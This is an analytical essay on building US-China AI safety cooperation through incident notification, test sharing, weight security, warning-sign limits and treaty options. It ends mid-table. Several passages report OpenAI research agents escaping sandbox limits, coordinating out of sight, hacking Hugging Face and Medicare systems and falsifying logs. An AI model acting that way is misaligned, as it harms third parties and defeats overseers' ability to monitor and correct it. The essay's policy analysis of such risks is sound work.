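# Building international AI safety cooperation on mutual self-interest instead of a comprehensive treaty: design options and precedents

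## The question and what a yes would require

International AI safety cooperation means the arrangements by which governments try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm across borders. The governments of the United States and China matter most because their firms build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They are also rivals, and neither takes the other's promises on faith. They could work towards a single binding treaty with inspectors, or set the treaty aside for now and collect small promises that each side would keep for its own reasons. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the body that sets standards against money laundering, argues for something close to the second approach. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that Washington and Beijing will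 not soon agree on values, but may only need to agree on what would be a catastrophe.

Whether that is enough depends on what such promises could add up to, and political scientists have a word for it.

### Regimes, narrow commitments and treaties

A regime is the set of rules, expectations and procedures by which states handle one issue, with or without a treaty or an organisation. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, gives the standard definition, which has four parts around which states' expectations converge: principles (beliefs about facts and about right conduct), norms (general standards of behaviour), rules (specific things to do or not do) and procedures for deciding together. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compared regimes to contracts and warned against seeing them as imperfect world governments. States that join a regime may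 bend its rules, renegotiate and sometimes leave, but they get a fairly stable idea of what the others will do.

A narrow commitment is a promise on one defined matter that does not require agreement on AI policy as a whole. The usual example is incident notification, a duty to warn another state promptly of a defined kind of accident or loss of control. A comprehensive treaty is one binding agreement that sets general limits on AI development, with inspection and enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence. Both are the first members of its Executive Council, and each checks compliance for itself.

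A comprehensive treaty and a narrow commitment differ in scope, meaning how much the parties must settle before anything starts. Legal force and the number of parties don't distinguish them, because a narrow commitment can be legally binding and the draft treaty begins with only two governing members.

"Mutual self-interest" here means that each side is better off complying, given what it expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each state chooses its best response to what it expects its rival to do, and an outcome is stable when neither can gain by changing course alone. Expectations matter because a state that would gladly report accidents to a rival that reports its own may prefer silence if it expects silence back. An agreement that passes the test for both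 sides is self-enforcing, meaning that no outsider has to enforce it because either side would be worse off if it broke the agreement.

This does not require the two sides to gain equally. Keohane points out that more powerful states help set the constraints within which states reach agreements, and that a voluntary choice does not imply equal outcomes.

Krasner, however, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, held that a regime involves more than the pursuit of short-run interest. Jervis did not count the limits observed in the Korean War, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, as a regime, because they rested on short-term calculation and behaviour changed when interest and power did. Susan Strange, a sceptic whom Krasner quotes, thought all so-called regimes were like this, "only too easily upset" once bargaining power or perceived interest shifts. If she is right, a commitment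 on AI will last only as long as the interest behind it, in a field where the balance of capability can move within months. Cooperation therefore has to rest on longer-run self-interest, where a state gives up a small advantage today because it expects to need the same restraint from its rival later.

### What the rivals share and what they contest

Krasner also argued that regimes have no role where states care only about the gap between themselves and others, because one side's gain is then the other's loss and they have nothing to bargain over.

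Much of the AI relationship between the United States and China looks like that. The clearest case is their contest over the technological lead. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Estimates of the lead differ. Trump put it at a year or more, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how states might enter and leave such agreements, assumes about seven months and notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to the size of the gap.

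The two governments also disagree about chip exports. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times. Wagman adds privacy, surveillance, censorship and military use to the list of disagreements. The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. At the UN Security Council, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control, while China favours governance centred on the United Nations.

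Three harms are different, because both sides would lose from them.

- Loss of control over AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Wagman has in mind agents that copy themselves, speed up the building of their own successors or evade oversight. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as a public one, which falls on the developer and the rival alike.
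- Biological or cyber attack by third parties with the help of AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give risks that no single state can manage as one of the ordinary reasons why rivals cooperate, and cite American and Chinese agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.
- An accident that one side mistakes for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to the US broadcaster VOA, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that word of any incident touching nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly.

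Both governments publicly accept some of this. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI always under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). When Trump refused to put "brakes" on American AI one weekend in September, he had just agreed to a channel for AI incidents.

The two lists overlap, however, so a commitment can concern a harm that both sides fear and still fail over something they contest. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques also make models more capable, and that testing a model for its knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons can expose information that governments guard. A warning about a runaway agent might likewise reveal to the rival how capable the agent is.

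### Two incidents in 2026

Loss of control was easier to dismiss as hypothetical before the summer of 2026.

In May of that year, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. The agents nonetheless began leaving one another notes in a package manager, the internal software they could use to download code libraries, and by 26 May one had used that software to reach the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the software and incidentally wiped the notes. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

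The agents were by then taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the public internet. Over the next days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took further credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. VOA, citing Reuters, put the number of agents at nearly 700 and said they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. None of this raised the agents' scores. Most already had the right string but carried on because they had read online about a stricter grader than the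 one OpenAI was using.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people handling the July outage did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Most of these facts come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

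The other incident happened earlier but was revealed later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had logged the event by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

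Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise. He objected largely to the 83-day delay between the breach and the notice.

The two incidents make the third harm on the list easier to picture, though neither crossed from one rival to the other or did grave damage, and they are no evidence about biological attack. Australia is an American ally and could take its complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. If a Chinese ministry found the same traces on a power-grid server, with the logs altered and a trail leading back to an American data centre, it would have to guess whether a person had ordered the intrusion, and for several days in July the company responsible for the agents could not have told the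 ministry the answer.

### Five conditions

For narrow, self-interested commitments to work as a basis for AI safety cooperation, five things need to be true.

1. The rivals fear some outcome more than they value the gain from ignoring it.
2. Negotiators can write a commitment against that outcome precisely.
3. The parties can notice breaches in time.
4. Such commitments cut risk materially, alone or as they accumulate.
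5. States and firms outside the commitments do not undo the effect.

Conditions 1 to 3 decide whether a commitment holds, and conditions 4 and 5 whether it is worth having.

A little arithmetic shows what condition 1 asks. Suppose that ignoring a commitment brings a state a sure gain $G$, but adds a probability $p$ of a shared disaster that would cost it $L$. If its rival complies, the state does better to comply as well when

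$$pL > G.$$

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the simplified version used here, which omits their terms for the size of the lead and uncertainty about the technology, the loss would then have to be about 6.7 times as large as the gain. For a promise to report accidents, $G$ may be no more than some secrecy and some avoided embarrassment, so a much smaller expected loss would be enough. The relevant values of $p$ and $L$ are the ones governments perceive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites as encouraging a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, but researchers and executives may not share the views of heads of government. Game theory supplies the structure of condition 1, and the record of talks between the two countries gives some idea of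 the values.

Condition 2 is hard to meet because "loss of control" does not yet have a definition that officials could apply quickly in an emergency. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger for notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare breach took place in Australia, outside both countries, but if an American agent breached a Chinese government portal in the same way, the incident would meet Triolo's trigger and, on what is publicly known of the damage, fall short of Chan's. Some of the warning signs that Wagman wants to write into a pact, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, would need still more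 definition. The nuclear, aviation and financial precedents show how negotiators have set such thresholds before, and technical studies offer evidence on which ones they could set for AI.

How much notice counts as "in time" under condition 3 depends on the promise. For a hotline, it may be hours. For a pause in development, it depends on how long a cheating party needs to build a decisive lead and how much monitoring costs. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), doubling the cost of monitoring makes cooperation impossible from the start. Wagman concedes that perfect verification (checking that another party is keeping its promise) is impossible, and would settle for making cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the better choice. The 2026 incidents show that, even when nobody is cheating, a government cannot report what its own companies have not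 noticed or have not told it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI firms to report. Evidence on this condition comes from game theory, nuclear inspections and the technical studies.

Supporters of a comprehensive treaty have the most to say about condition 4. A narrower promise is easier to write and to check, but it is likely to remove less danger by itself; a phone call, for example, does not stop an AI agent. Meeting conditions 2 and 3 therefore tends to make condition 4 harder to meet. The reply is that small promises accumulate. Sisson expects no breakthroughs but thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones, while Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can support. Theory will not settle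 this disagreement, but the nuclear, aviation and financial cases can at least show whether narrow arrangements grew and what they prevented.

Condition 5 concerns those outside the deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* repeats an old finding that rivals cooperate more easily when the stake is large and the players are few, which favours a deal between two. But such a deal would leave out a lot, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and a regime that governs only Western developers would not reach them. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. Aviation and finance offer evidence on how insiders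 have got outsiders to follow their rules, often by controlling access to a market. Evidence on whether the rest of the world would join is most likely to come from the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

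## The commitments on offer, and the treaty alternative

Analysts and AI developers have proposed at least seven narrow commitments that rival states could make. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) uses the phrase "AI safety in parallel" for a modest and pragmatic approach. The phrase describes most of the seven fairly well, since each government would act within its own borders and let the other see part of the result. Only the agreement on warning signs would by design slow AI development, and supporters of a treaty start their argument from that fact.

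### Reporting accidents and sharing tests

With incident notification, each government requires its companies to report defined kinds of incident and promises to pass the serious ones on to the other government. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), has a draft list of reportable incidents that includes theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and significant loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report, a deadline GCSP takes from aviation, nuclear power and public health.

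Some incidents on the list are defined more clearly than others. A theft of weights is a specific event that can be dated, but "behaviour outside intended limits" could cover much of what a laboratory sees in routine testing, so negotiators would need to add a threshold of harm. They would also need to specify when the 72-hour reporting period starts. If it starts with the company's log entry, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before it told Australia. If it starts with the breach itself, a company can miss the deadline without knowing about the breach.

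A notice could be short, stating only what happened and when, whether the agent is still running, and how to recognise it. The receiving state can partly check it against the evidence on its own damaged machines. A failure to report is harder to detect. It may come out if the accident reaches the other country, but an accident that never leaves the laboratory probably stays secret.

A distrustful state would still want such an arrangement because it would get information it could otherwise obtain only by spying. If its own agents caused the trouble, it would also have some chance of being believed when it said that nobody gave the order. A Jewish World Review column quotes Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as saying that without mutual visibility, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst".

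An exchange of test methods would be easier to start. Government testing bodies would share how they test for dangerous abilities before a model's release, covering which tasks they set, how hard they push the model, and how they tell whether it has detected that it is being tested. They would not share their models or results. China has set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Both sides therefore have a body that could do this.

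Participants could meet on a regular schedule or before major releases, and some of their material would come from accidents. OpenAI, for example, built adversarial tests from failures it had observed in a model working on long tasks, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

A state can check a testing method by running it on its own models, but the exchange doesn't show whether the other side uses the method or acts on the results. The state may want the exchange anyway. Americans can download Chinese open-weight models, so a biological danger that Chinese testers miss could also threaten the United States. American AI agents can likewise reach Chinese networks. The two sides would probably begin with tests for deception and loss of control, because tests for biological or nuclear knowledge can themselves expose secrets.

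### Keeping hold of weapons and weights

According to Perry World House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 on behalf of their countries that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. In a broader version, each government would promise that a person, not an AI system, decides on any major military action. The promise would apply whenever a government's forces design a command system or prepare an attack.

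The two states exchange only statements of policy. Neither is likely to let the other inspect the software behind its nuclear forces, so there is almost no way to check compliance. The nuclear promise is worth making even so, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in their own hands. They give up little by making it, and each would rather that the other side's missiles did not depend on a machine's interpretation of radar data.

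The broader promise would require states to give up more. Perry World House notes that many other dangerous uses of frontier AI also have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws for cyberattacks. Negotiators would also have to define "major". Air defences that have to fire within seconds can't wait for a minister's approval, so the promise would probably have to cover only decisions to start hostilities or strike the other side's territory.

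Governments could also lose control of a model if its weights were stolen. Criminals or terrorists who copied them could run the model on their own machines with the safeguards removed, and neither government could switch it off. Under a weight security commitment, each government would promise to make its laboratories reach an agreed level of protection before they train a model above some threshold. RAND, an American research organisation, rates this protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met SL3, the level at which it could probably stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. To keep out a state's intelligence service, a company would need SL4 or SL5, and perhaps help from its own government's agencies.

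This difference in levels makes the commitment more plausible between rivals, because each may want to steal the other's weights but not want anyone else to steal them. They could agree on SL3 without either promising to stop spying.

Verification is awkward because a thorough inspection would show the rival how to break in. The two sides could instead exchange the standard and a certificate from a domestic auditor, and report thefts under the notification rule. A state benefits if its rival's laboratories become somewhat harder to rob, even if it suspects the rival of overstating their security. The commitment does not address open-weight models.

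### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman proposes negotiating when to slow or stop AI development, and thinks it a mistake to negotiate how fast AI should advance. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Besides growth in the share of AI research that AI does alone, she suggests increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp advances towards biological or cyber capabilities, unusual jumps in computing power, and working practices that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. When the signs appeared, specified development steps would slow or stop before anyone built the capability.

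*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for companies, has a simpler trigger, which is a model failing a set of tests. Its developer then pauses certain work, other developers hear about the failure and pause related work, and they resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The loosest version relies only on public opinion to put pressure on developers. In stricter versions, developers jointly agree to pause under set conditions, or one auditor tests several companies' models.

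Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed a number to attach the trigger to. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the correct token (the basic unit of text) at each of $N$ positions, its average error is

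$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i ,$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. OpenAI tracks $L$, known as log-perplexity. On data from OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

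Those differences look small. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, $e^{-L}$ is the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct token. This is about 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4, 47 percent at a score of 0.76 and 50 percent in the window where OpenAI expects the next surprises. A limit set on this scale would have to be quite precise.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki had already reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this method. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes an industry standard that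 would set a first limit and specify what developers must achieve before they pass it, with further limits to follow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the test at the first threshold should be whether people can monitor the models.

So far this is one company's proposal. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Microsoft's AI chief objected that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki concedes this because developers test on different data. Of his other caveats, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces, the most damaging for a safety limit is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore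 stay within the limit and still make its model much more dangerous. Even so, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the measure is much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently.

Each state would promise to make its domestic developers stop at the line. Pachocki's September essay names third-party auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers, and OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. States would exchange test scores and perhaps declared computing power. But a score is only as reliable as the laboratory that reports it, and a laboratory would not report scores from a secret training run. Evaluators placed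 inside companies would help, although Wagman points out that they solve the problem within the laboratory and not between rivals.

A common limit would also affect the leader and the follower differently. Suppose American laboratories are seven months ahead and reach the limit first. If better monitoring takes more than seven months to develop, Chinese laboratories will reach the limit while the Americans wait, and the American lead will be gone. The follower has an obvious interest in such a deal, but the leader has one only if it fears what lies beyond the limit more than it values being first and can see whether the follower stops too. OpenAI's enthusiasm deserves some caution for a similar reason. Wagman grants that when leading companies ask for a slower race, it is fair to wonder whether safety also serves their competitive interests, though she finds this suspicion harder to sustain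 after the events of 2026.

### Certification and peer review

Some proposals aim at a country's whole system of regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. A certified country would promise to hold its civilian AI developers to minimum international standards. Its own regulator would oversee those developers, and the organisation would assess the regulator.

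Other members would enforce the standard through trade by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues model this on the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls.

They also address a familiar problem with sanctions. Punishing a violator hurts the punisher too, so each state would rather leave it to the others. After some lead time, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Each member would then enforce the rules to protect its own access to the certified market, and members who wanted to let a violator off would have to organise a collective exception. The arrangement depends on the size of that market. If the United States and China each led a rival bloc, members of one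 might be able to bear exclusion from the other.

The plan appeals to a state that distrusts its rival because no foreign inspector needs to enter its laboratories. Trager and colleagues stress this and warn that states may try to use monitoring to gain access to frontier technology. The state also protects itself from badly regulated imports and can keep exporting. However, states must first agree on the standards, and two features of the plan look harder to implement than they did in 2023. Read literally, a ban on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI would cover any car or washing machine whose software engineers had used an uncertified coding assistant. And if certification gave China access to the chip market, Washington would be giving up some of its technological advantage in exchange for Chinese regulation.

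Peer review has softer consequences. Experts from other members assess a country's rules on a schedule and publish what they find, and countries that do badly lose reputation and investment. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model because states ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure. In her version, panels of public and private experts would assess both states and companies on outcomes rather than on technical processes, which would be obsolete within months. Good performers would gain trust and market access, and poor ones would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but would put it inside a broader coalition, such as the G20.

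*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, sets out a more detailed design. The forum would sit under the G20 and review domestic regulators, with no treaty or binding rules. States outside the G20 that have a large AI developer, possibly including the United Arab Emirates, could also join, and the developers would have votes. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies, and each state's share would depend roughly on how many qualifying companies it hosts. A country with half the companies would have about a third of all votes through its government and another sixth through its firms. This arrangement would suit the United States and China, but perhaps few others.

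SCSP argues that Washington should want Beijing to take part because any rules the members agreed on would cover more of the world economy, and even a deadlock would give China less opportunity to rally other countries behind its own rules. China would have a comparable reason to attend. The check on each side would be a review in which the other's experts read its rules and question its regulators, but neither could be sure that its counterpart's laboratories followed those rules in practice.

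Public listing gives a review its force, but it is also the step rivals are most likely to quarrel over. Listing works only if investors believe that a bad report reflects poor regulation rather than recent tension between the two countries.

### An agent escapes

Incident notification is the easiest of these commitments to test with a hypothetical case, here one somewhat worse than either of the 2026 incidents. An AI agent in a laboratory in country A gets onto the internet through a software tool and takes over some rented servers. Looking for more computing power, it breaks into a hospital network in country B, where appointment and laboratory systems fail and surgeons cancel operations. A and B are rivals but have a channel for AI incidents, and A's law gives companies 72 hours to report.

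1. *Detection.* The hospital notices first, as Hugging Face did in July. B's engineers trace the traffic to servers in A and find altered logs. With a channel, B can ask at once whether A knows of an agent that has got loose, and A can put the question to its laboratories. Without one, B has the traces of a skilled intruder on a rival's territory, and its security services will probably start from the assumption that somebody sent it.
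2. *The company's report.* The laboratory finds the agent, shuts down the copies it can reach, saves the records and tells its own government what the agent did and which passwords it used. If the law imposes no such duty, lawyers may advise waiting until the facts are clear, and weeks could pass, as they did after the Medicare breach. In that time A's government could deny the whole affair in good faith and look like a liar later.
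3. *The government's decision.* Officials in A must decide whether to tell B. Hospital failures meet any likely definition of a reportable incident, so with an agreement in force they have a fairly narrow question to answer. Without one, they argue about everything at once: whether an admission creates liability, what it reveals about the laboratory's capabilities, and whether B might never find out. Saying nothing is the easiest choice for a divided government.
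4. *The message.* A's duty officer contacts a named counterpart in B. The message says that the intrusion was an accident, lists the servers and passwords involved, and gives the time at which the laboratory shut the agent down. It need not describe the model. Without a channel, the news travels by embassy, by press statement or, as in Australia, by email to whatever address someone can find.
5. *The reply.* B confirms receipt and compares the list with its own logs. If they match, it has grounds to believe the account, and it can tell A about copies of the agent that are still active in the hospital's systems. If B has heard nothing, it may break into the data centre to stop what it takes for an attack. A would then see a hostile state inside one of its leading laboratories, with no reason to connect this to a hospital.

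The obvious abuse is for A to attack B on purpose and report an accident. The comparison in the last step gives some protection, because A would have to share details that help B fix its vulnerabilities, and the excuse would become less believable each time A used it. But the comparison would not expose a well-prepared lie the first time. B might reasonably wait a day because of the message without treating it as proof that the attack was an accident.

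### The case for a treaty

Even if everything in that example went right, the laboratory in country A could be training a stronger agent the following week. A government could report every accident, share its tests, secure its model weights and keep people in charge of its missiles while its companies race as fast as before. Supporters of a comprehensive treaty see this as the basic defect of narrow promises, which address the accidents that the race produces but do not slow the race.

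The argument is stronger if nobody can recover from the worst accident, because reporting helps people learn only from failures they survive. Wagman herself warns that governments may intervene too late if they wait until a model can replicate on its own or evade control. In his September essay, Pachocki judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI laboratories called in July for government support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that any limit short of a truly global agreement will fail, because voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

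A treaty might also be easier to define than some of the narrow promises. Officials can count chips and measure the size of a training run, but they can disagree about whether an agent's behaviour counts as loss of control. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Regulators of frontier training would have to deal with only five to ten large firms.

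Belfield's plan borrows two institutions from the nuclear field. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (an "IAEA for AI"), would harmonise and monitor national rules and also promote research and shared access to the benefits. National rules could grow from today's reporting duties into risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres, and approval before release. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would allow only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards to import the most advanced chips. It would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, followed by random audits.

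A verified halt goes further. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computation. It combines hardware limits, such as caps on the number of operations, with a global registry of chips and legal controls on production and export. They argue that the system needs all three. At the figures such proposals cite, a computing cluster that performs $10^{20}$ operations a second could, at full use, complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations in $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours. Inspectors who learned of the cluster after a week would be too late, so they would need the registry to know in advance where the chips are.

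Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt of this kind in a draft treaty, with the United States and China leading a coalition. They would restrict the scale of training and dangerous lines of research, but leave people free to use today's safe applications. They assume that the parties distrust each other, so they make verification central.

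China has its own supporters of a comprehensive approach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. It argues that AI risks cross borders, so separate national rules can't contain them and no country can escape their effects. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Belfield would build on those controls, so two advocates of comprehensive rules can want treaties that are hard to reconcile.

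The usual objection is that the states in question have not consented. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes that opponents of a moratorium frequently appeal to the race with China, and that US-China competition has stalled discussions on global AI governance. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is a small exception. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that political will exists and want to show what a pause would require.

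Good verification does not remove this difficulty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but can't give the state a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, whoever settles disputes, and each side's initial declaration of how many chips it owns.

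This reply gives a good reason why a treaty may not be available now, but it does not show that narrow promises would be enough. Governments' willingness to consent can also change. Before the two countries' officials met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that recent incidents with rogue AI had made talks on loss of control critical, and it saw signs of an opening. Some treaty supporters would build what a treaty would need now, so that it is ready if political will arrives.

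The two camps are closer on sequence than they appear. GCSP observes that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime. Belfield, who wants one, expects it to take years or decades, calls the path incremental, and would use access to chips as the incentive to join. They disagree more sharply about whether there is time for an incremental approach. This disagreement is clearest over the agreement on warning signs, the one narrow commitment that would restrain the race, because it needs much of what a treaty needs: a line that both sides accept, a way to see who has crossed it, and a leader willing to stop.

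The table below compares the options. Its last column is a judgement based on the two countries' positions in late 2026.

| Option | What each side must do | What it must reveal | Where the burden falls unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Make companies report, then warn the other government | That an accident happened, and how to recognise the agent | The country whose firms run the most capable agents probably sends more warnings |
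| Exchange of test methods | Show how it tests models before release | Test designs, but not models or results | The side with better tests gives more |
| Human decision over force | Keep a person in charge of nuclear use and major attacks | A statement of policy | The broader promise costs more to the side that relies more on automated weapons |
| Weight security | Hold laboratories to a common standard of protection | The standard and an auditor's certificate | Developers of closed models bear the cost; open-weight developers fall outside it |
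| Warning signs and common limits | Make developers slow or stop at an agreed line | Test scores, perhaps computing power | The leader stops first and may lose its lead |
| Jurisdictional certification | Regulate to a common standard and bar uncertified AI from its market | How its regulator works | The United States may have to sell chips to a certified China; China must accept an outside verdict on its regulator |
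| Peer review | Let foreign experts assess its rules and publish the result | Its rules and how it applies them | The side with weaker rules risks investment and reputation |
| "IAEA for AI" with a chip treaty | Accept international monitoring of its rules and, in time, its data centres | Large training runs and the location of advanced chips | The United States gives up some freedom over chip exports; China accepts monitoring to get chips |
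| Verified halt | Stop all training above a ceiling | Nearly all large-scale computing | The leader gives up the chance to extend its lead; the follower gives up the chance to overtake |

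## What game theory says about agreements without an enforcer

No court can make the United States or China keep any of these commitments. Each government would have to decide repeatedly whether keeping its word is still in its interest. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, where the result for each party depends on what the others do. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides the problem into two stages, in which states first bargain over which agreement to have and then have to enforce it. Two small games are enough to introduce enforcement.

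### Two games

Suppose that states A and B have each promised to hold back some dangerous line of AI development. Each can keep the promise ("restrain") or break it ("race"), and neither sees the other's choice until later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might look like this, with A's number first in each cell:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

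If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would break the promise even if it were certain that B would keep it.

Swapping the 3s and the 5s produces the assurance game:

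| | B restrains | B races |
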